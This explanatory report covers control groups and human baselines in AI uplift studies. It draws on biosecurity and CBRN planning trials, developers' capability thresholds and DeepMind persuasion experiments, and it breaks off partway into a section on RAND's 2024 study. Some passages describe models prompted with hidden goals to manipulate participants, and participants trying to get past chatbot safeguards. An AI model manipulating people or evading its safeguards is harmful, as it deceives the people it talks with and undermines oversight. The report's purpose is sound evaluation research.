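# Human baselines and control groups in AI uplift and capability comparisons

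## What uplift studies and human baselines compare

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The task may be harmless, such as fixing a bug in a computer program, or it may stand in for a dangerous one, such as planning a biological weapon. In a capability comparison, an AI system and people do the same task separately, and researchers compare their scores. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND working paper published after interviews with 16 practitioners, describes uplift studies as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial, the design used to test drugs. It reports that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about AI.

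Uplift studies and human baselines both depend on a comparison. If people with access to a model solve 30% of some tasks, that score is evidence about the model only when compared with someone else's. Researchers must therefore decide who is in the comparison group, what they may use and how they are compensated. Paskov and colleagues document solutions such as standardised task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure, which can keep tasks and software the same across studies. These don't determine who is in the comparison group, so the choice of group may still affect the result.

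### A simple uplift study, from recruitment to result

In a hypothetical study, a developer hires a research team to find out whether its new model helps people write a workable plan for a routine laboratory procedure. The team must first decide whom the result should describe. If the concern is people with little training, it might admit only first-year science students. That rule sets an eligibility floor, the least training a participant may have, and an eligibility ceiling, the most. It is also the team's first choice of comparison group, made before anyone has used the model. The participants with AI and those without it come from the same pool, so the rule affects both groups' scores.

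Recruitment narrows the pool further. An advertisement offering a flat fee will probably attract different students from one offering a bonus for every workable plan, and students who can earn a bonus have more reason to try hard.

Suppose 200 students sign up for a study, and the team randomly assigns 100 to a treatment group, which uses the model, and 100 to a control group, which does the same tasks without it. The team wants to know how each student in the treatment group would have done without the model, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because a student who has already done a task with the model cannot do it again as if for the first time. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, in talent and diligence as well as in anything the team recorded, so the control group's average can stand in for how the treatment group would have done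 without the model. If the students had picked their own groups, the keenest users of AI might all have ended up in the same one.

The team must also decide what the control group can use instead of the model. It may provide textbooks, allow web searches but no AI models (an internet-only control), or allow any AI model already available to the public and withhold only the new one. All of these are legitimate control groups, but they measure different things. An internet-only control shows what the new model adds for someone who would otherwise have no AI, while a control group with older models shows what the new release adds beyond what is already public.

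During the study, some control participants may open a chatbot on their phones, which researchers call contamination. The team can lock down the computers, or search the logs afterwards and exclude anyone who cheated. Excluding people partly undoes the randomization, since the participants who cheat may well be the ones who were struggling. Participants who drop out partway cause the same problem.

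At the end, graders who do not know which group a student was in judge whether each plan would work. This is the primary endpoint, the one outcome the team named in advance to test its main question.

### The two measures of uplift, and the human baseline

The uplift difference is T − C and the uplift ratio is T ÷ C, where T is the share of the treatment group that succeeds and C is the share of the control group that succeeds. In the invented study, 30 of the 100 students with the model write a workable plan, compared with 20 of the 100 who have only the web, so the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (roughly, the range of values plausible given the data) runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the team could not yet rule out that the model makes no difference.

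Now keep the tasks, the model and the grading as they are and change only the people or what the control group may use.

| Participants and control condition | T | C | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students, control has textbooks only | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| First-year students, control has the web but no AI | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| First-year students, control has the web and an older AI model | 30% | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 |
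| Graduate students, control has the web but no AI | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 |

Giving the control group better tools raises C but not T, so both the difference and the ratio shrink. Changing the participants changes both T and C. With the same control condition, the graduate students gain the same 10 points as the first-year students, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2 because the graduates' control score is higher. The difference is D(g, c) = T(g) − C(g, c), where g is the kind of participant and c is what the control group may use. These numbers are invented and show only that g and c can affect uplift. Published trials are needed to estimate how much.

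A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers compare with the performance of an AI system working alone. The control students' results could serve as one. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts by itself and 40 of its plans are workable. That is twice the 20% success rate of first-year students with the web, but below the 50% rate of graduate students with the web. Researchers can't use random assignment to make this comparison fair, because they can't assign a person to be a model. They have to match time, tools and number of attempts themselves, and then argue that the match is fair.

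Test conditions can change a result even when no people take part. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cut the published score of its main model, GPT-6 Astra, on a biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. The evaluator, SecureBio, had run Astra with web search on and the comparison models with it off, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The correction was small, but it came from a mismatch that control conditions are meant to prevent.

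A good score for the AI alone does not guarantee uplift, either. In the invented figures, the model alone scores higher (40%) than the first-year students who use it (30%). That could happen if the students lacked AI literacy, the skill of getting useful work out of a model, and so asked for the wrong thing or overruled good advice. A model that fails the whole task may still provide uplift by supplying the one step that a person could not manage.

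### What the developers' thresholds compare

These distinctions matter in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a document that links stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Several thresholds describe help that a model gives people, so an uplift study is the natural way to test them.

The documents change often. Anthropic (2026) describes the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 as a comprehensive rewrite, and it has revised the text several times since. This report uses version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised to "evolve" that framework but gave no new thresholds and no date. OpenAI kept using the old levels. On 30 October,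 Infobae reports, it rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, as High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety cases, tighter sandboxing and wider monitoring, all of which concern safeguards rather than how capability is measured.

OpenAI's wording on biology and chemistry comes closest to specifying a control group. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" to novices and so enables them to create known threats. The control condition is therefore a novice with unlimited use of the tools that existed the year before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which excludes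 complete beginners. Researchers cannot build "meaningful" into a study, and deciding whether a score difference is meaningful is a separate problem. Recreating the tools of 2021 for participants in a later year is another.

OpenAI does not apply even this definition consistently. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model, gave the threshold as whether the model could "meaningfully help a novice" to create severe biological harm, with no mention of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for its legal duties, mixes two baselines. A model sits in the lowest of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", with no year attached. The second tier repeats the 2021 wording. A model that adds little to what anyone can find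 online today could still greatly help someone with only the resources available in 2021, and would then fit both tiers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves more unstated. Its threshold for known weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. "Significantly" implies a comparison with what people could have done without that help, but the policy does not say what that alternative is. The policy also describes the people being helped differently from OpenAI. A physics graduate meets Anthropic's example, but the word "relevant" in OpenAI's definition might exclude the same person from a biology study.

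For novel weapons, Anthropic does name the alternative. Its threshold concerns a model that could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote gives an example of "otherwise": a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A control group based on that example could use a chatbot, unlike one based on OpenAI's 2021 wording.

In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm on a severe scale. A footnote specifies a baseline without generative AI, but the glossary defines neither "uplift" nor "reference scenarios". Google also describes the actors by their resources rather than their knowledge, so a study could recruit people with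 biology doctorates and small budgets and still fit the wording. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it identified its risk scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement, and it called its estimates of the harm highly uncertain.

When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account what other publicly available models can do. Its reasoning is that a release adds little risk if equally capable models with weak safeguards are already available. A model could therefore reach the threshold when compared with a world without generative AI and still be judged acceptable because it adds little to the risk that already exists.

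The thresholds for AI research use human baselines as well as uplift. Google's level for full automation is a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic would count its threshold as met either if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress sped up dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automation. OpenAI's High level is an uplift threshold, met when the model's effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant, measured against the same researchers' 2024 baseline. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its phrase about compressing two years of progress into one meant a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities, after readers pointed out that it could also mean doubled researcher productivity.

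OpenAI uses no comparison group for cybersecurity. When it prepared to release Astra, it restated the Critical threshold as a model that can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal. Checking whether a model meets this threshold doesn't require a control group, but it also doesn't measure how much a human attacker would gain from the model.

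A model can be rated against an uplift threshold without an uplift study. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. The High rating of GPT-Rosalind-6 rested partly on a set of questions on biological risk that the model answered alone. Infobae reports that it scored 85.0%, with every refusal counted as a correct answer, against an "indicative" threshold of 80%. Such a test is easy to repeat for each new model, and a high score is a reason for caution, but the test has no treatment or control group, so a novice's gain can only be inferred from the score.

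The word "uplift" has begun to appear in discussions of tests that don't measure how much a model helps people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without human steering. In that account, OpenAI says it does not yet have an "indicative threshold" for "concerning uplift", although the test had no human participants whose performance the model could have raised.

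## Novices, students and experts as participants

Uplift depends partly on how much training the participants have, because training changes both what people can do unaided and what they can do with advice. A beginner may get correct advice from a model and be unable to follow it, while an expert may follow the same advice easily but gain nothing because they already know it.

### Starting skill and the size of uplift

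For example, suppose a person succeeds at a task only by working out what to do, with probability p, and then doing it, with probability q. The success rate is then p × q. If the model helps only with the first part and raises p to p′, the uplift difference is (p′ − p) × q and the uplift ratio is p′ ÷ p. The table applies these formulas to three kinds of participant, again with invented numbers.

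| Participant | p | p′ | q | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1% | 7% | 6 points | 7.0 |
| Student | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 81% | 85.5% | 4.5 points | 1.1 |

Students gain the most percentage points because the model gives them knowledge that they lack and can act on. Beginners have the highest ratio of success with the model to success without it, but only because hardly any of them succeed without it, and 93% still fail with it.

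The ranking also depends on the task. If participants only have to write a plan and not carry it out, q is 1 for everyone, and the beginner gains 60 points, the student 40 and the expert 5. A study that grades plans may therefore find the largest uplift among the least trained people, while a laboratory study of the same model finds it among people with some training.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot trial, also distinguishes knowledge from execution. Earlier biology studies mostly tested whether a model helped people write attack scenarios or laboratory protocols. The pilot measured laboratory performance, on the grounds that the skill needed to carry out complex protocols is one of the main barriers for novices.

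The two-part task is a simplification. If a model could look at a photograph of an experiment and explain what went wrong, it would raise q as well as p, and beginners would gain much more in the laboratory.

### Knowledge of the field and AI literacy

Participants also differ in AI literacy. Knowledge of the field raises the scores of both groups, but AI literacy raises mainly the treatment group's score when the control group has no AI. A study that recruits keen chatbot users will therefore tend to report more uplift than one that recruits people who have never used a chatbot, even if both sets of participants have the same knowledge of biology.

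*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) estimated the ability of 667 people to solve reasoning problems with and without AI, and found that these are separate traits. People who were better at inferring what others know or believe did better with AI, but not when working alone. On average, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised it by 23. The most able people scored highest with AI, but the less able gained the most. The two-part task predicts this pattern when participants don't have to carry anything out.

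*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an early RAND Corporation biosecurity study, gives an example of what AI literacy might do. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for feasibility, and the scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. RAND also ran three extra teams with unusual backgrounds. Two had relevant operational experience but little experience of biology or language models. The third, the "black cell", knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations.

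Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND added the black cell partway through because some other teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. Its average score was almost twice that of the corresponding ordinary teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model.

That conclusion is plausible, but the black cell is weak evidence for AI literacy in particular. It was one team of three people, and Walsh notes that they were also skilled at interpreting academic literature. RAND had no comparable team with only internet access, so nobody knows how well such a team would have done.

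In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) asked 85 people to use GPT-4o to find five changes in behaviour that would cut a household's energy bill. They divided the participants into four groups by knowledge of building energy and AI literacy, and compared them on 20 measures. Only the rate at which people identified appliances differed significantly (p = 0.037), and it varied with AI literacy rather than knowledge of energy. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model had an equalising effect.

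The evidence for that is weak. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average even if the groups are identical. All 85 people used the model, so the study shows that people with different backgrounds reached similar results with AI, but not that they gained equally from it, because the knowledgeable participants might have done well without it.

Jung and colleagues also relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge and literacy. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) reports a mismatch between such self-ratings and objective tests. A screening survey that asks applicants how good they are with AI may therefore sort them badly, and a short practical test would probably work better.

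Training participants is another option, but it may not be enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, novices who used the models more did no better, possibly because four hours of training was too little. When participants use a model badly, a trial understates how much the model could help a more skilled user. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.

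### Amazon's study of people with a little training

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about who counts as a novice. A team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights tested whether a pre-release model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Participants planned the attacks only on paper. A radiological attack spreads radiation without a nuclear explosion.

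The team wanted people with "some, albeit minimal" technical training, and set an eligibility floor and ceiling for each domain.

| Domain | Eligibility floor | Eligibility ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in chemistry or a related field |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in the life sciences |
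| Radiological | One completed college-level course that covered radiation | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in physics or a related field, with coursework in subjects such as nuclear physics |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

In the chemical and biological domains, equivalent professional or recreational experience also counted towards the ceiling. The nuclear domain had no floor because its scenario involved acquiring and smuggling material, which ordinary degrees don't teach.

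Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media, and more than 2,000 registered. Staff checked each registrant's coursework by hand, asked about experience with language models and tried to spread each experience level evenly across the groups. The researchers report 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531.

The study had three groups of nearly equal size:

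- The control-only group planned an attack on the first day with an ordinary search engine and no model.
- The AI-only group planned an attack on the first day with the model.
- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then returned on a second day to revise the same plans with it.

This design separates two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the model's effect on a plan written from scratch, measured by comparing the AI-only group with everyone who worked without the model on the first day. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement in an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's second-day scores with its own first-day scores.

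Some of any improvement on the revisionist measure could come from the extra time rather than the model. Participants worked for six hours in the first session and four in the second, and no group spent a second day revising without the model. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the search engine would have made it possible to measure the effect of the extra time.

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model, after facilitators removed phrases that would have revealed it. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan, and the team called in another grader when two scores were far apart. The technical experts rated each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The operational experts assessed whether the attacker could carry out the stage and avoid being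 stopped.

Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only if it meets two conditions. The gain must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when researchers run many tests. It must also equal at least 10% of the scale, which is about one point on an 11-point scale or ten points on a scale from 0 to 100%. The second condition prevents a tiny but statistically reliable gain in a large study from counting as material. At least one measure must meet both conditions for both new plans and revised plans.

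Only the radiological domain met this rule. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. In the chemical domain, the model improved some operational aspects of revised plans but not their science.

The team separately tested whether the model's help reached the standard of an educator with a doctorate, and set the pass mark at 10% of the sampled work. The model passed in all four domains.

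| Domain | Material uplift | Share rated expert-level or better |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

The chemical and radiological domains have almost the same instruction score but opposite uplift results. This is possible because the instruction test has no control group. It measures how highly experts rate the model's help in plans that people wrote with it, but not whether participants could have managed without the model. Good instruction adds little if participants can find equally useful help with a search engine, or if they cannot use the instruction to write a better plan.

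A further test compared the graders' estimates of success with the historical record. Graders gave the radiological plans a 23% chance of delivering the weapon. The pass mark was 7%, the share of recorded radiological plots that got that far. The same estimate would have failed in the biological domain, where the mark was 26%, and in the chemical domain, where it was 55%. The different pass marks therefore explain part of the difference in results between domains.

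Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological weakness and updated its content filters before wider deployment. Gupta and colleagues say that the model was back below the thresholds in follow-up testing under the same framework.

### What the floors and ceilings leave out

Amazon's biology participants had taken at least one relevant course but had not completed a degree in the subject, so its finding of no material uplift doesn't cover complete beginners or biology graduates. Yet a biology graduate fits the wording of Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

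Gupta and colleagues excluded untrained people, arguing that they cannot turn a model's instructions into action and face so many other barriers that the added risk is minimal. Both reasons are plausible for a real attack, but Amazon's participants only wrote plans. Untrained people might well have gained more than anyone else on a written task, because they start from almost nothing and never have to carry the plan out. Excluding them could have made the measured uplift smaller, and it means the study cannot test the assumption that they are harmless.

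They also give two reasons for excluding highly trained people. The first is that these people can already plan an attack, so including them would confuse their existing ability with the model's contribution and inflate the result. This is unconvincing for a study with a control group, because existing ability cancels out when researchers subtract one group's score from the other's. Experts who needed no help would lower the average uplift. In the invented figures for the two-part task, the student gains 20 points, but the average gain across equal numbers of beginners, students and experts is about 10, so restricting the study to students roughly doubles the uplift.

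Gupta and colleagues argue that most safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a serious threat, and that testing experts does not answer that question. On this view, using experts as a ceiling makes sense as long as nobody draws conclusions about non-experts from the result.

The different limits also make it harder to compare the domains. Gupta and colleagues attribute the variation in uplift to the model's uneven abilities and to how knowledge is structured in each field, but the participants' training also varied. Everyone in the radiological group had taken a course that covered radiation, and some could have been physics students with nuclear coursework, while the nuclear group could include people with no relevant training. If a model helps most when people know enough to use its advice, some of the radiological uplift may come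 from the choice of participants. A study could check this by giving one group tasks from several domains, or by recruiting people with different levels of training within one domain.

### OpenAI's comparison of experts and students

In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time. All participants did the same five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

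GPT-4 raised the mean accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 0.25 for the students. The two groups differed in more than their knowledge of biology, so this gap alone does not show that trained people make better use of a model.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Model given to the treatment group | Research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse risky questions | Standard GPT-4 |
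| Conversations that included a refusal | About 1% | About 10% |
| Daily use of language models outside the study | Very few | About half |
| Mean gain in accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Mean gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI gave only the vetted experts the unrestricted model, for security reasons, and found that students with the standard version spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The unrestricted version also differed in other ways, such as writing longer lists. The gap between the experts' 0.88 and the students' 0.25 therefore combines the effects of expertise and of a less restricted model. The trial cannot separate these effects, though giving the standard model to half of the experts in the treatment group would have helped.

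The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, which made them a poor stand-in for undergraduates. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare them directly with the experts. An education limit like Amazon's, which excluded people who had completed a degree in the subject, might have prevented this mismatch. OpenAI found no effect of earlier experience with language models on accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out.

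The scoring rule may also have hidden some gains, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who found nothing. If students were more likely to make early mistakes, the rule would have hidden more of what they learned from the model.

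OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift", and none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Whether that correction was appropriate became the main dispute about the trial. OpenAI had compared the two conditions separately for every outcome, task and group of participants, and the correction makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. With ten tests, for example, a p-value must be below 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. This guards against chance findings but makes real effects easier to miss, especially with only 25 people in each condition. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

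Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was the wrong choice because it is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI's trial had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He also noted that the number of experts who scored at least 8 out of 10 rose on all five tasks. He calculated that if the model had no effect, all five would rise by chance only once in 32 times.

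Marcus is right that a single test of accuracy suits the question better, but his calculation overstates the evidence. It treats the five tasks as independent coin flips, but the same people did all five. If the random draw put a few stronger biologists in the treatment group, they could have raised all five results. His most dramatic figure, a fourfold rise in success on one task, comes from one expert in 25 succeeding without the model and four in 25 with it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur about one time in six.

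The total accuracy result also has a problem, because OpenAI reported five outcomes and did not single out total accuracy as the primary endpoint. Anyone who picks it afterwards already knows that it passes the significance test. Marcus's proposal of a larger trial of experts, with one test registered in advance, would avoid this. OpenAI accepted that ordinary significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while in a safety evaluation a missed danger may be much worse.

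The trial weakly suggests that experts gained something, but it gives no firm estimate of how much more they gained than students. It tested a model that is now several generations old, so its results are limited evidence about current systems.

### Whether uplift to experts matters more

Marcus said of the trial that few non-experts got "over the hump" while experts seemed to get help at every stage, and he added that a single malicious expert could cause a catastrophe. His argument is part of a wider objection to studies like Amazon's and Active Site's, which recruit people with little training.

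Experts may be able to use a new AI capability before novices can, because they know which questions to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer. In earlier work that Jung and colleagues review, experts adjusted their trust in an AI system as they saw how well it performed, while novices kept relying on it too much. If developers wait for novices to succeed before they tighten safeguards, experts may already have had the same help for some time.

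Past cases give the objection some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. According to Mouton and colleagues, the cult's biological attack failed because its members did not understand the bacterium well enough. A language model could arguably be most useful to a capable team with one specific gap in its knowledge.

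The main argument for testing novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose that one person in a million, whatever their training, would commit mass murder if they could. In a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology doctorates, that makes about 300 potential attackers in the general population and 0.2 among the biologists. If a model raised each expert's chance of success by 15 percentage points, it would add an expected 0.03 successful attacks. Raising each novice's chance by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, would add the same number.

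This calculation is crude because it assumes that intent is equally common in both groups and that every attack does the same damage. If experts' attacks were a hundred times deadlier, novices would need an uplift of one percentage point to match them. But no trial with a few hundred people can detect a gain of one in ten thousand, so a study that finds no uplift among novices doesn't show that they add less risk than experts.

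It is also unclear whether experts benefit first. OpenAI's trial suggests they do, but its experts had a better model. Riedl and Weidmann, by contrast, found that people with less ability gained the most on reasoning problems. Neither result applies easily to laboratory work, where a novice may lack the practical skill to use the advice and an expert may lack only one piece of information.

Experts are also hard to recruit, and they differ from one another much more than beginners do. A researcher who has spent three years growing cells and one who has spent twenty years studying viruses both count as experts, but a small trial that happened to put more of the virus researchers in one group could produce a misleading result.

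A crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Each expert would do one task with the model and a different, equally hard task without it, and half of them would use the model first. In Amazon's crossover group, everyone instead started without the model and then revised the same plan with it. The balanced design requires pairs of equally hard tasks, and experts who use the model first may apply what they learned to the task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.

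The objection is a good reason to add experts to trials, but it gives little reason to stop testing novices. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about novices, so a trial of experts cannot show directly whether a model meets it. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns the work of world-leading specialists, so a trial of undergraduates would be close to useless for assessing it.

Both sides also tend to overlook people between novices and experts, such as someone with a bachelor's degree in biology who is very good at using AI. These people know enough to act on advice, still have gaps in their knowledge that a model could fill, and greatly outnumber people with doctorates. Amazon's ceiling excluded them from its biology group. OpenAI may have recruited some of them as students, but it didn't report their results separately.

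## What the control group is allowed to use

Even with the right participants, a study can give a misleading answer if its control group has the wrong resources. Students with the same training will probably produce very different plans depending on whether they work from memory, with a textbook or with a web browser.

### Five controls and what each one measures

Control participants with **no aids** work from memory. Comparing the treatment group with them measures everything the model contributes, including facts that anyone could have quickly found online. Few real users work without aids, so this control tends to overstate what a new model changes.

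Giving the control group a **textbook or fixed reading pack** tests whether the model is more useful than good written material on the same subject. Researchers can reuse the pack a year later, whereas the web will have changed. But whoever assembles the pack decides how hard the control group's task is. If it contains the one paper that solves the problem, participants skip the search for it, which may have been the hardest part.

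**Web search** without AI, the internet-only control, measures what the model adds to information people can already look up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations, describes it as the usual choice in safety testing. It also warns that researchers have a lot of freedom in designing such a control. Keeping AI out of the control is also a growing problem.

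A control group with the **web and an earlier AI model** shows what the new model adds to the AI that people already have.

A **human tutor** can answer the control group's questions and correct its mistakes, so using one as the control tests whether the model can replace a knowledgeable helper. This is close to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which is about replacing a world-leading specialist. Tutors are expensive, and they vary in how much they help, from a patient virologist who might be more useful than any earlier model to a bored teaching assistant who might be less useful than a search engine.

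Suppose that 60% of a treatment group succeed at a task, and that researchers run four control groups alongside it. The numbers are invented.

| Control group's resources | Control score | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio | Verdict if the limit is a ratio of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aids | 10% | 50 points | 6.0 | Over the limit |
| Fixed reading pack | 20% | 40 points | 3.0 | Over the limit |
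| Web search | 30% | 30 points | 2.0 | Under the limit |
| Web search and an earlier AI model | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 | Under the limit |

The model and the people using it are the same in every row, but the result changes between the second and third. Any control score above 24% puts the model under the limit, because 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5. A limit on the difference between the scores would have the same problem. If that limit were 20 points, the model would be over it in the first three rows and under it in the last.

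A claim that a model "triples" success is incomplete unless it specifies the control condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for uplift studies, includes a results-reporting template with a field for the comparison condition.

### What "internet-only" means in practice

Even when researchers use the same label, their rules differ. Three biology studies each had an internet-only group.

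| Study | What the control group could use | What it could not use |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | English-language websites | The dark web, print materials, AI assistants |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Active Site) | Search engines, databases, preprint servers, online textbooks, and forums for reading only | AI tools, which firewalls blocked, and any contact with other people through posts, chat or email |
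| Zhang (Scale AI and SecureBio) | Ordinary web search and other sources of information | AI models, including Google's AI summaries |

Active Site's ban on contact with other people probably matters most. Outside a study, a novice who gets stuck can post a question on a forum and may get a reply from someone who knows the answer. Active Site had a good reason to forbid this, since outside help would make it impossible to tell what a participant could do alone. But the treatment group could ask a model the same question, so some of any measured uplift would come from being able to ask questions at all. Only a control group with a human helper could show how much.

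In Active Site's trial, the treatment group received access to AI models and training in how to use them, so the trial measured the combined effect of the two.

### Written material as the control

A fixed text is a natural control in persuasion research, where the obvious alternative to talking with a model is reading. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their position on a question of public policy, personal finance or health from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards on screen, while the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges.

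In one AI group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the other, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. They also picked cards that favoured one option, so the comparison measured how much more a conversation changes people's minds than a slanted text does.

Afterwards, participants stated their position again and faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaigning organisation that the researchers had invented.

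On public policy, both AI groups moved people more than the cards did on three of the four measures: strengthening an existing belief, reversing a belief, and willingness to sign the petition. On finance, both also did better on three measures, but the third was willingness to stake a bonus rather than make a commitment without money. On health, the model instructed to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

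Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation has to be tested separately in each area. They may well be right, but their control also differed between areas. The policy cards imitated summaries of opinions from a Google search, the finance cards imitated analysts' cases for and against a fund, and the health cards contained invented focus-group reviews. If people find reviews more persuasive than analysts' arguments, a model would look weaker on health than on finance even if it were equally persuasive in both.

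Every participant saw some kind of argument, so the experiments cannot show how far the cards alone moved people or how large the model's total effect was. The cards also differed from the chats in both format and authorship. One of the 33 guidelines recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout but no AI. A chat window that delivered prewritten text would have come closer to that and shown whether the model's replies or the chat format made the difference.

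Persuasion research also has an equivalent of the human tutor. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and than people with a financial incentive to persuade. Outperforming a human persuader is a harder test than outperforming a card, and it is more relevant to the fear that campaigns will replace paid persuaders with software.

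### RAND's 2024 study

RAND's study of attack planning is an early example of an internet-only control in biosecurity. It tested two language models from the summer of 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest, but its design shows how much can depend on a small control group.

Each of the four scenarios had one internet-only team and one team for each model, making 12 ordinary teams. Three extra teams, all on scenario 3, brought the total to 15. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on their team's plan.

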